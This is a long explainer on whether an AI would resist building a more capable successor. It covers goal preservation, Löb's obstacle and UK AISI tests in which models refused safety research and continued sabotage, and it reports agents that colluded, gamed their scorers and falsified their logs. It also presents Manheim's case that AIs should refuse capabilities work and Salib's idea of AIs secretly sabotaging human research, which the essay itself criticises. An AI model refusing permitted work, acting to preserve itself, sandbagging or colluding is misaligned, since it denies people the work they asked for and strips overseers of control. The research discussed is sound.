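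Bostrom doubted that such limits would make an AI safe, and Gans repeats his argument. The AI can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it might use ever more resources to recount. Salib gives the example of an AI that has to clean the dust from exactly one room and consumes a large share of the world's resources checking for specks. Both examples assume that the AI values every small increase in certainty and that nothing else it values gives it a reason to save resources. An AI that stopped checking at 99% certainty would not have this problem. Developers can try to build such an AI, but they can't be sure of succeeding if AIs acquire unintended goals as easily as Salib believes.

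An AI that doesn't care who achieves its goal, like the chess robot that only wants games to be won, still has reason to resist a successor with a different goal. For example, a successor that casts metal instead of bending it is as bad for an AI that wants metal bent by anyone as for one that wants to bend it itself.

Some models' stated goals are modest. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), researchers asked several experimental models how they would extend their own capabilities if they had the resources. One answered that it would not seek to, because its role was to assist humans. The answer shows what the model had learned to say in training, and the model might behave differently if it actually had the resources. Even if the answer was accurate, a model that does not seek to improve itself might still help build a successor if its developers asked.

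Salib has since written, with Goldstein, that large language models don't have the arbitrary goals, hard for humans to understand, that the classic arguments imagined (*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, 2025). A passion for bending metal is one such goal. Successive language models learn from much of the same human writing, so a successor might share most of the incumbent's goals even if their goals weren't identical.

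That would make a failure less bad for the incumbent. If a misaligned successor were worth 0.8 to the incumbent instead of 0, the incumbent would do better on average by building at any chance of alignment above 1 in 11, even with no threat of replacement. If a misaligned successor were worth more than 1, the incumbent would be better off with the successor however the training turned out.

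## Whether an AI could improve without losing its goals

An incumbent AI that wants a more capable successor but fears a misaligned one could look for an improvement that preserves its goals. The options range from running the same weights on faster hardware to training a new model from scratch. Smaller changes are safer for its goals but tend to improve its abilities less.

### Running faster

Moving to a faster chip doesn't change a model's weights or any goals they contain. Critics of Salib's argument therefore say that more speed and processors could make an AI much more powerful while posing hardly any alignment problem.

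Salib accepts that this kind of improvement would be fairly low-risk, but he expects it to be limited. To get much faster hardware, an AI would have to take many complicated steps in the physical world, perhaps even building a semiconductor factory, which would give people more chances to notice and stop it. This objection is weaker when the speed comes from better code, as it did with AlphaEvolve.

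Salib also doubts that the goals are completely safe. Following Bostrom, he imagines a computer simulation of a whole human brain that runs at very high speed. If it ran 1,000 times as fast as the original, a one-second pause in a conversation would last 17 minutes for the simulation, and an hour's wait for a delivery would last six weeks. The simulation would solve problems differently, value its time differently and find slow physical objects hard to deal with. Salib thinks an AI and its faster copy could come to differ in the same way, and that the copy might acquire new goals.

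Most of these differences affect how an AI pursues its goals, not the goals themselves. A faster AI whose goal is to bend metal might give up on slow machines and look for other methods, but its goal would be the same, so its slower twin would have little reason to object. Its goals are more likely to change if it keeps learning while it runs, because it would go through a thousand years of experience in one year. Salib's worry is therefore more serious for that kind of AI. The weights of today's language models usually stay fixed while they run, although notes from earlier work can affect what they do next.

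### Making copies

An exact copy also starts with the incumbent's goals, but the two become rivals if the goal is "maximise the metal that I bend". Salib adds that even copies with no such conflict might not achieve what each of them wants, because large groups such as companies and governments often don't act in line with their members' goals. For example, a thousand copies that all want as much metal bent as possible might each keep some steel in reserve in case the others ran short, which would leave a large amount of steel unused.

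An incumbent could reduce these risks by giving each copy a single task, deleting the copy afterwards and forbidding it to make further copies. The copies' goals would have little time to drift. A copy that only wants some metal bent, no matter who bends it, has no objection to being deleted once the work is done, but a copy that wants to do the bending has a reason to avoid deletion. Deletion is therefore least reliable for the copies most likely to become rivals.

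### Better tools

The incumbent could also keep its weights and give itself a better scaffold, a search engine or specialised models. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved in this way. The main risk is that a tool, such as an agent that runs a factory on the incumbent's behalf, may be capable enough to act on goals of its own.

Better tools can also change what the incumbent believes, and its new model of the world may not include the thing it values. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this an ontological crisis. Suppose an AI has the goal of protecting every species in a forest. Better genome sequencing then shows that two of those species interbreed so freely that no clear line separates them. The AI still has the same goal, but the goal no longer determines what it should do.

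People usually keep their values through such discoveries. *Embedded Agency* suggests this is because people value things like friends and homes, not the particles those things are made of, so a new theory of physics changes little. The paper leaves open what would happen if the everyday concepts themselves changed, as they might for a system that came to understand the world much better than people do.

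Some critics of Salib expect an AI to get well beyond human ability by running faster, copying itself and using tools, before it has to risk any other changes. It could then use that ability to check more dangerous changes. The evidence so far, from the Darwin Gödel Machine and METR's NanoGPT test, suggests that these methods stop producing gains before that point. But both results depend on the models used, and a stronger model might gain much more from the same methods.

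### Further training and new models

Further training puts the incumbent's goals at more risk because it changes the weights. The goals may still survive, since each round starts from the existing system and may alter only a small part of its behaviour. The incumbent can compare its behaviour before and after training and keep the old weights as a backup, but someone other than the changed system would have to decide whether to restore them.

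Small changes can also add up. Suppose each new version makes the same choice as the previous one in 99% of cases, and the incumbent's tests can detect only differences of more than 2%. Every version passes when compared with the one before. If the differences never cancel out, version 50 makes the same choice as the original in only about 61% of cases. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the drift by the third round.

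This comparison is hard to interpret because the training is meant to improve the system's decisions, so a later version should sometimes disagree with the original. The original may not be capable enough to tell which disagreements come from better judgement and which from different goals.

A new model is riskier still because it starts from random weights. Like Salib's casting AI, it may come to value something else even if it is given the same objective. The incumbent can influence the successor's training data, scoring and tests, but a successor can pass every test and still act differently in a situation the tests did not cover, such as one in which the incumbent can no longer stop it.

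### Improvement by proof

The essay *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* argues that a capable agent would want a guarantee that its improved version shares its goals. The strongest guarantee would be a mathematical proof.

Schmidhuber designed his Gödel machine to require such a proof. *Gödel Machines* describes the machine's initial code, which contains axioms about its hardware, the code itself and its utility function. A proof searcher in the code tries possible rewrites together with possible proofs that they would be useful. The proof must also show that the machine would gain nothing by waiting for a better rewrite, so it won't make a small improvement that prevents a larger one.

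Schmidhuber's survey *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) points out that a Gödel machine can rewrite any of its code, including its proof searcher. But the machine judges every rewrite by its current utility function, so one that values paperclips will switch to collecting steel only if it can prove that the switch would lead to more paperclips.

Such proofs are hard to find for real software, and even a valid proof is only as reliable as its axioms. A machine with a false description of the world could prove that a disastrous change was safe. The machine also needs its goals written as a mathematical function, and nobody knows how to extract one from a trained neural network.

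Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, doesn't rule out this approach, although it is sometimes taken to. The theorem implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program will behave safely. But an AI needs only one better successor that it can analyse, and it could design the successor to make that easier. Limiting itself to designs it can analyse might slow the AI's improvement if the most capable designs are also the hardest to analyse.

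### Löb's obstacle

An AI may be unable to prove that its successor is safe, even if its axioms are perfect and the successor is simple. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) examines when an agent would approve building a very similar agent, which would approve another in turn, like identical tiles spreading across a floor.

Suppose an incumbent acts only after it has proved that an action is safe for its goals. Its proofs use a fixed set of axioms and rules, which we can call T. It wants to build a successor that uses the same T and follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. The incumbent can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because if it could predict them all, the successor would be no more capable than the incumbent. It has to reason in general terms:

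1. The successor acts only after it has proved in T that an action is safe.
2. So for any action the successor takes, there is a proof in T that the action is safe.
3. Anything that T proves is true.
4. So any action the successor takes is safe.

The incumbent can confirm the first step by reading the successor's code, but it can't prove the third. In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb showed that if a system like T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. If T could prove that conditional for every P, it could prove every statement, including false ones.

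His argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let P be any statement, such as "it is safe to press this button", and let L be the sentence "If T proves L, then P". Suppose we add to T the assumption that anything T proves is true.

1. Suppose T proves L. T can verify its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Together with L, this gives a proof of P. So if T proves L, T proves P.
2. By the assumption, if T proves P, then P is true. So if T proves L, P is true.
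3. This is exactly what L says, so T has now proved L.
4. It follows from step 2 that P is true.

The same argument would also prove "it is dangerous to press this button" or "0 = 1". An incumbent that assumed its own proofs were always right could therefore prove that any action was safe. If it doesn't assume this, it can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that an AI rewriting its own code has the same difficulty, because it can't even confirm its present reasoning is sound.

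The obvious way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker system. If the incumbent uses T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can approve only one with a still weaker system. If the incumbent starts ten levels above T, its line of successors reaches T after at most ten steps. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because every series of downward steps ends after a finite number of steps.

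The weaker systems also lose real mathematical ability. In one mathematical game, a player cuts the heads off a hydra, which then grows new ones. The standard axioms of arithmetic can prove that the player always beats a hydra of any particular height, but they can't prove that the player beats every hydra, which the next system up can prove.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to create an endless series of agents whose mathematical ability never falls below a chosen minimum. In the first, each agent relies on the next agent's proofs only under a condition that it can check for any single case but can't prove for all cases. As a side effect, an agent using ordinary arithmetic would believe that standard set theory contradicts itself, which mathematicians have no reason to think. In the second, an agent's trust in its successors lasts a certain number of generations, but no agent knows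 how many are left. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't make endless self-improvement impossible, but both solutions require an agent to hold strange beliefs.

Weaver suggests a more practical arrangement, in which the successor may think but not act. It could search for proofs, for example, while the incumbent's original code checked each one before any action, so the incumbent would never have to rely on a proof it hadn't seen. A machine that modifies itself would have to leave some of its code permanently unchanged. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so such a machine could still become far more capable. But it could never improve the part that does the checking, and it could act only when it had a proof.

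### Trust without proof

Few decisions require mathematical certainty. Mathematicians use arithmetic every day without an independent proof that it is reliable, and an AI could also settle for being fairly sure that its successor would keep its goals.

Standard theories of rational belief don't make this easy. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also affects several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. It proposes two alternatives that avoid the obstacle. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the consequences of its beliefs, so it has no good way to describe an agent that is 90% sure of the answer to a long calculation.

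Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, was an early attempt to fill this gap. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and revises them as it works out more. Its reasoning counts as good if, roughly, no betting strategy that is quick to compute can make unlimited profits from its probabilities. An agent that reasons this way can expect its successor's reasoning to be right without proving that it always will be, so Löb's theorem is no longer a direct barrier.

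The researcher Abram Demski has largely given up on the approach based on Löb's theorem. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he says that probabilistic results could be strong enough and would need less suspicious solutions. So far there is only a limited result, for agents that make decisions by logical induction. He suspects that this research mainly applies to AIs that build other AIs, and only when the first AI's values are completely specified. An incumbent AI would be building other AIs, but no trained model has completely specified values.

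Reflective oracles, an earlier idea, let an agent form accurate beliefs about agents like itself. They avoid paradoxes by giving random answers to questions that would otherwise lead to a contradiction. But they assume that an agent can find out the result of any computation, including its own. Such an agent could easily trust a successor, because it could foresee everything the successor would do, but no real computer has this ability.

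A 2025 theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport also relies on the strong assumption that an agent knows exactly which choice its future self would find best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers what happens if the agent is slightly wrong. The error carries over into the final guarantee but doesn't grow. If the agent's estimates are off by at most one unit of utility, no change to itself can look more than one unit better than staying as it is. To eliminate that apparent advantage, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learned, for every change it might consider.

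Another possibility is an AI that estimates what is true by weighing informal arguments. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) finds it plausible that such a system could trust itself, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to it. But nobody yet knows in detail how such a system would work.

None of this work solves the problem of an incumbent that doesn't know exactly what it wants. *Embedded Agency* argues that an agent unable to fully describe its goals will struggle to guarantee that a successor will serve them. The survey compares the successor's problem to helping a toddler, who may be too inconsistent to have clear goals, may want things that make no sense, and may seem to want almost anything depending on how you ask. A highly capable successor that sincerely tried to serve the incumbent might find the incumbent's goals just as confused. It would then have to decide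 what the incumbent "really" wanted, and the incumbent might not accept the answer.

### Whether an AI has an advantage over humans

An AI that doesn't demand proof would have to align its successor by training and testing it, as humans do. It might be better at this than humans are, especially if it has access to its own weights. At present this access would help little, because an AI can interpret its weights no better than its developers can. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an article on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares compare it to a person's access to their own neurons. They expect that AIs will eventually understand their weights well enough to edit them, or will design systems that are easier to understand.

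The ability to make copies is a more useful advantage. An AI can change a copy of itself, see how it behaves and delete it if something goes wrong. It can also put an unmodified copy and a candidate successor in the same situation and compare what they do. This lets it test whether the successor shares its goals without writing them down. A person checking an AI against human values would need to ask other people, who might disagree, and asking them is slow and expensive.

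Even a large number of tests leaves some uncertainty. If a successor behaves well in 3,000 randomly chosen test situations, the incumbent can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than one in 1,000 situations of the same kind. A successor that makes a million decisions a day could still misbehave in almost 1,000 of them. The tests also reveal little about situations of a different kind. A successor with other goals might recognise a test and behave well until it had enough power to pursue them.

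Some critics of Salib believe an AI's goals would be simpler than a human's and therefore easier to pass on. If so, an AI that wanted only paperclips could improve itself with confidence, while one with complicated human values would have to be more careful. Salib's argument would then be weakest for the most dangerous systems.

But a goal that is easy to describe can still be hard to train into a system. Opening chests is a simple goal, but the AI in the virtual world learned to collect keys instead. An incumbent's actual goals may also be much more complex than the ones its developers intended.

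### Passing on traits through training data

One experiment suggests that an AI could pass on some of its traits without describing or even knowing about them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained more than numbers in the required format. They then trained the original model, without the owl instruction, on 10,000 of these sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the trained model named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

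Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, which also made it misbehave in other areas. They then had it produce numbers and removed those with well-known bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining numbers still became more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a student model that starts with the same weights as its teacher. A small enough training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's will never move its weights away from the teacher's overall, whatever the outputs are about. Patterns that affect one set of weights this way may not do so for another.

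An incumbent could therefore use its own output to pass traits to a successor that starts from the same weights. This could help preserve its goals through further training, but probably not in a new model that starts from random weights, where those goals are most at risk. Liking owls is also a much simpler trait than a goal that guides long-term plans, and even that preference did not transfer completely. An incumbent might also pass on faults that it does not want its successor to have.

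### Fixing failures and passing on goals

AI systems can already do some of the research needed to align other systems. Anthropic's Claude agents did much better than two human researchers in an experiment on using weak models to supervise stronger ones. An AI might use the same skills to align its own successor.

However, the agents had a clear target because people had written the scoring rules and knew the correct answers. The agents could try many methods and keep whatever raised the score. Developers can often fix other known failures in a similar way. For example, if a model falsely claims to have run a test, they can collect examples, train it to report honestly and measure how often it still makes false claims.

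An incumbent that wants to pass on its own goals has no such list of correct answers. It can use its own decisions as a guide, but some will be mistakes and others will reflect habits it doesn't care about. A successor trained to copy every decision will copy the mistakes too. To do better, the incumbent needs to know which decisions express its goals, but it lacks that information. The agents' success is therefore good evidence that AI could become skilled at training a successor to meet a given standard, but weaker evidence that an incumbent could supply the right standard.

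### Which goals an AI would keep

An AI that could choose its successor's goals might also decide to improve them. Some people hope that a more intelligent AI would recognise its harmful goals as flaws and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would correct only what it considers a flaw. They compare it to a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined, which may only make the killer more dangerous. An AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't want to start caring about it.

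Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect every goal to survive unchanged. A system with conflicting drives may have to weaken some of them, and its other drives will determine which. For example, an AI with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth. They warn that any humane goals developers had managed to give an AI could disappear in an afternoon if the AI decided it would rather have others.

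A model's statements about such changes are poor evidence of what it would do. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different. It replied that it would like to remember earlier conversations and to understand ambiguity and emotion better. They give this answer little weight because language models will also say that they are hungry.

Their comparison is less convincing when they claim that AIs by default have none of the machinery behind human motives. Language models learn from human writing, and developers train them further to be helpful and honest, so their goals could be closer to human ones than a drive to bend metal would be. An AI with good goals would have the same reason to protect them as an AI with bad ones.

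## Whether AI systems would hold back improvement

An existing AI system that has good reason to fear its successor will slow AI progress only if it notices the danger before working out how to remove it, it has some say in whether anyone builds the successor, and no other AI system is willing to build the successor instead.

### When an AI would notice the danger

Salib thinks an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, seeing that an improved AI could threaten its goals, and aligning the improved AI with those goals. An AI that can improve itself but doesn't see the threat goes ahead with improvement. If it sees the threat but can't align the improved AI, it stops. Once it can, it goes ahead again. The table lists the six possible orders and how dangerous Salib initially rates each for people.

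| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see, align | Improves for a while, then stops until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see | Improves without stopping | High |
| See, improve, align | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| See, align, improve | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Align, see, improve | Improves without stopping, as soon as it can | High |
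| Align, improve, see | Improves without stopping, as soon as it can | High |

Salib considers "see, improve, align" by far the most likely order, because he thinks each ability requires most of the previous one and something more. To see the danger, an AI must know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be an expert in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build a capable AI with the right goals. Someone looking for a way to build an AI with the right goals would probably find many ways to build capable AIs without them along the way. Human experience fits this order, since anyone who has watched *Terminator 2* can understand the danger, only a few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

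Salib thinks the other orders would usually be good news if they turned out to be likely. For example, AIs would tend to learn alignment before self-improvement only if alignment were easier. People can already improve AI, so they would soon solve alignment too. AIs would tend to learn alignment before they saw any danger only if alignment came about without deliberate effort, perhaps because every sufficiently intelligent system arrived at the same moral principles. A worse possibility is that each system automatically takes on the values of whatever built it. Salib finds it hard to think of a mechanism that would reliably do this. The subliminal learning experiment with owls suggests a partial one, but mainly for models that start from the same weights.

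This reasoning assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for AIs. An AI can test changes on copies of itself, so it might learn to align its successor well before people learn to align AIs. It would then hold back only briefly, and the delay would give people little time.

The claim that seeing the danger comes first also applies only to an AI that improves itself deliberately. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib pointed out that GPT-4 might help produce the next generation of models just by writing text to train them on. An AI can do that without being an expert in machine learning or understanding what the text is for. Similarly, an agent that has to make a piece of chip software faster will check that the new version still gives the right answers, but it is very unlikely to ask whether someone will use the software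 to train a rival. Salib's paper sets aside systems that have no model of their own goals, because they are tools that people use to improve AI. But an agent that understands its goals may still behave like one of these tools if it never connects a routine task with its own future.

### The predicted plateau

Salib infers from the order he expects that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". This contradicts the usual story of takeoff. He defines human ability as doing any mental task about as well as an average person. He expects an AI at that level to understand the danger and stop, so people and AIs would be trying to solve alignment from a similar starting point. If people solved it first, they could align the existing AIs with human goals, and those AIs would build only successors that were aligned too.

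Progress had not plateaued by late 2026. Models were writing most of the code at Anthropic and leading about a quarter of its research, and progress there had sped up. This doesn't refute Salib, because the models had no say in whether the next generation was built and simply helped when their developers asked. People also disagree about whether the models had reached the level at which he expected progress to stop.

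With this condition, the prediction can't be refuted, but it is also much less useful because it doesn't cover what will happen while developers are in charge. Salib warned in the paper that people could waste the opportunity by pushing AI past human ability themselves, and he said in the interview that the leading companies were deliberately building systems that could improve AI.

His account of what motivates an AI is easier to test, because even a model with no authority over its successor can refuse to work on it or do the work badly. If current models feared their successors and were willing to act on that fear, developers should see some of this behaviour.

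### Whether models refuse or do the work badly

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for this behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Another model played the user and made up the results of each command. The tasks included writing training data for a model, summarising experiments and choosing a system to monitor a model's behaviour. In some versions the assistant was helping to change or monitor itself, and in others it was working on a different model.

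Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample of them and found only false alarms.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused, though, and some of their reasons sound like Salib's. They objected to research meant to weaken a model's tendency to preserve itself, and sometimes said this tendency was valid and worth keeping. They also said an AI shouldn't take part in its own training without human approval. But they refused about as often when the research was on a different model, so a threat to themselves doesn't explain the overall rate. The purpose of the research mattered much more, as both models refused safety research, such as reducing self-preservation or changing a model's values, far more often than ordinary improvements, such as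 making a model better at mathematics.

Salib's argument predicts the opposite. An incumbent that feared a more capable successor should object to making it better at mathematics, but these models objected mainly to changes in a model's character or freedom of action. An assistant might, however, see even a different model as its replacement, in which case the two versions of the task would differ less than the researchers intended.

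Some refusals were also easy to overcome. When a model working alone gave up on a task, the software prompted it to continue, and after two or three such messages the model sometimes stopped refusing. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help one researcher with a related project until the researcher explained in writing why the work was important, while the early Opus 4.5 still refused.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and two earlier models in 297 scenarios. None of the four sabotaged the research unprompted, and refusals to help had almost disappeared in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

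UK AISI also tested what a model does when sabotage is already under way. It generated records of an AI sabotaging safety research, cut them off at various points and gave them to each model as its own earlier work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after a record that included reasoning about sabotage, it usually presented the work as harmless. This shows that a model can carry on a hidden plan, but UK AISI supplied the plan, so the test is not evidence that Mythos Preview would have started one or that it opposed a successor.

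All of these results have the same weakness. When asked, the models could tell the sabotage scenarios from real work, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. A model might also hold back only when it was sure nobody would catch it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's own tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

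Deliberately weak work, which researchers call sandbagging, would be especially hard to detect. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) described one route to catastrophe in which a model spreads its sandbagging thinly over a large amount of safety research. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested probably gave up promising ideas because they lacked judgement, but a sandbagging agent could have produced the same two papers.

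Overall, the evidence counts somewhat against the idea that current models fear more capable successors. It counts much less against Salib's claim about future systems, which might have more definite goals and be better able to act on them.

### Whether a refusal would make any difference

Developers choose which models to train and what to train them for. If a model refuses to help, they can reword the request, split the job into parts that look harmless, train the model to comply or give the job to another model. They can also prevent a willing model from helping. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's June 2026 system card, which describes new measures to make Claude less effective at helping people develop leading language models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up companies that break its terms of service. If a user finds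 Claude strangely bad at such work, the cause might be Anthropic's policy rather than Claude's reluctance.

The researcher David Manheim nevertheless thinks that AIs should refuse. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* (2025), addressed largely to AI systems of the near future, he argues that an AI has little to gain from making AI more capable before anyone has solved alignment. In his view, the model that does the work is building its own replacement, and the company will stop running the old model once its users no longer complain. The company will also try to give the replacement the company's goals, which are unlikely to match the old model's, and it will probably fail even at that. He also expects the fastest-moving companies to take the least care over alignment.

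Manheim also addresses AIs that wouldn't mind if humans lost control. He argues that perhaps nobody would then be in control, though such an AI might imagine that systems like itself would be. AIs would compete with one another until all of them had barely enough to survive, which would be almost as bad for them as for people. He concludes that an AI with any freedom to choose its research should refuse all work that isn't clearly for safety.

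He accepts that this may change nothing, because a company can keep trying until its AI complies, or punish it for refusing. One reader of Manheim's essay asked whether developers could train the refusals away. Another answered that this would be harder than it sounds. An AI that can tell training from real work may learn to comply only in training. Refusals nearly disappeared in UK AISI's later tests, which suggests that they aren't very persistent, although UK AISI doesn't say what caused the change. A developer could also monitor an unwilling AI closely enough to stop it from sandbagging. The methods researchers are developing to control dangerous AIs would work equally well on an AI holding back for good reasons.

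One objection is that training rewards an AI research assistant for getting research done, so it may come to believe whatever lets it continue, such as that its present methods are good enough to align a successor. People at AI companies are under similar pressure. Another reader replied that AIs will think more clearly as they become more capable, so they should settle the question faster than people have. But clearer thinking could also lead an AI to conclude that it can align its successor. In answer to one version of this objection, Manheim writes that his argument would have succeeded if an AI solved alignment instead of doing the capabilities research its company had asked for.

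Another objection is that an AI that expects to be replaced anyway has less to lose by gambling on a successor of its own. Manheim's point about replacement gives such an AI a reason to build its own successor quickly rather than refuse.

An AI's refusal has more influence if people are prepared to listen. An AI that openly says a project is too dangerous gives its developers information they may not have had, and leaves the decision to them. One reader doubted that they would stop, because the AI's best arguments might be hard for people to follow, and managers under pressure from competitors would have a strong incentive to treat the objection as a fault and train it out.

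### The AI that cares least

A company that gave its AI a real veto would still have competitors. Suppose twenty AI systems can build a successor, and nineteen refuse because they expect it to have different goals from their own. The twentieth builds it anyway, because it doesn't care what the successor's goals are or wrongly believes they will match its own. If, for illustration, each system independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all twenty refuse is only about 12%.

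The AIs in Salib's paper may care whether their successors pursue their goals, since those goals are ambitious enough to make them improve themselves. But an AI doesn't need ambitions of its own to build a successor. The agent that speeds up chip software without considering what the software is for could do it, as long as a person tells it what to work on.

Developers also do some of the selecting, since they have strong reason to keep using the models that help and to change or drop those that don't. Over several generations, this would favour AIs with little objection to being replaced. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an advocacy essay, reports that newer models object to their own retirement less than older ones do, which would fit such a process.

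Refusals can have some effect without being unanimous. If the most capable model refuses, its developer has to use the best model that agrees, and progress slows by roughly the difference between the two models' contributions. That difference is small when several companies' models are only a few months apart, but would be larger if one system were far ahead of the others.

### How AIs might keep an agreement

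Salib responds to the selection argument that AIs may find it easier than people to agree to hold back. A simple game illustrates the difficulty they would have to overcome. Two AIs at rival companies each decide whether to build a successor. Each cell of the table gives the result for AI 1, then the result for AI 2. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | AI 2 holds back | AI 2 builds |
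|---|---|---|
| **AI 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **AI 1 builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each AI gets one point more by building, whatever the other does. So both build and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of an arms race.

Salib suggests in a footnote that the real situation may be easier. If an AI fears its own successor, being the only one to build is worth less to it, say 2 instead of 4. Each AI then does best by doing what the other does, whether that is holding back or building. Economists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan. Neither AI gains by cheating, but each has to be confident that the other will hold back too.

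Computer programs can sometimes solve even the harder game. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. Suppose AI 1 submits these instructions: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, build." If AI 2 submits the same text, both hold back and get 3. If AI 2 submits anything else, AI 1's program builds, and AI 2 gets at most 1. Neither can do better by changing its program, so the agreement holds without a court or treaty to enforce it.

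People can't do this because they can't show one another their exact intentions. AIs might be able to, but the method is harder to apply to real systems than to short programs. Two companies' models will never have identical code, so each AI would have to understand the other's code well enough to predict its choice. Salib notes that this may be a difficult interpretability problem, and neither people nor AIs can yet read a model's weights that well. Each AI would also need proof that the code it had seen was the code the other was running, and the other AI's company might not provide that proof.

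An AI that knows another system is an exact copy of itself, facing the same choice, can expect it to make the same decision. However, copies rarely face exactly the same choice, and different instructions or work histories could lead them to opposite conclusions. And if companies own different models, copies of one model can't decide for the others.

Salib's remaining reason is that very few AIs may be able to improve themselves. When he wrote, dozens of research groups could make breakthroughs in machine learning, but no known AI could. The first such AI would have nobody to coordinate with, and a group of three or five would find it easier to agree than a group of fifty. This advantage would last only until other AIs caught up. Salib expects people to keep making highly capable systems, and the agreement would hold only if each new one joined.

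In July 2026, a large number of AI agents cooperated without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) studied the incident, in which OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. They divided up the work, followed rules they had made up, and in some cases ran experiments that risked their own scores but would help the rest. About 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

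This makes Salib's claim that AIs could coordinate on a large scale more believable, but it is little evidence on whether they would coordinate to hold back a successor. Each agent wanted a passing score, and a general trick would have helped all of them, so they had little reason to cheat one another. At least some of those that took risks for the group believed they had already disqualified themselves. The agents also worked at a single company. Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the participants were probably copies of an unreleased OpenAI model. Holding back improvement would require AIs from rival companies to give up something each might want, and keep doing so for years.

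### If AIs obstructed human research

An agreement among AIs wouldn't stop people from building better AI, so Salib suggests that the AIs might also try to obstruct human researchers. They could corrupt data, add bugs to code, damage hardware or produce false results that led researchers into dead ends. Like people, they would want to protect themselves from a misaligned superintelligence, but they would also want to avoid being replaced. Salib suggests that by doing this, AIs might prevent humanity from destroying itself, which people seem likely to fail to do.

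If sabotage worked, however, people would already have lost control of the most important decision about AI. A few systems would be secretly deciding what humans could build, and nobody could overrule them or check whether their reasons were good. An AI that refused openly would leave that decision with its developers. Slowing one company also wouldn't be enough to keep an AI from being replaced. One reader of Manheim's essay argues that an AI determined never to be replaced would have to stop all research that could lead to a misaligned superintelligence and prevent people from ever shutting it down in response, which is roughly equivalent to taking over the world.

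Obstruction would also undermine the benefit Salib expects from a pause, that people might solve alignment before the AIs do. Safety research uses much of the same data, code and computing power as capabilities research, so sabotaging one could easily damage the other. An AI whose goals differed from its developers' might even want to damage both, because people who solved alignment first could use the solution to change its goals. Another reader imagines an AI that gives people pieces of its own alignment problem disguised as pure mathematics, while making sure it finishes the solution first.

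People might not notice if AI systems were holding back improvement. In the July incident, METR found that agents had learned to falsify parts of the records of their own actions, although only on a small scale. If AIs that did most of the research made it fail a little more often, their developers would see more failed experiments and unproductive ideas, as they would if good ideas were becoming harder to find.

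## What models do when told they will be replaced

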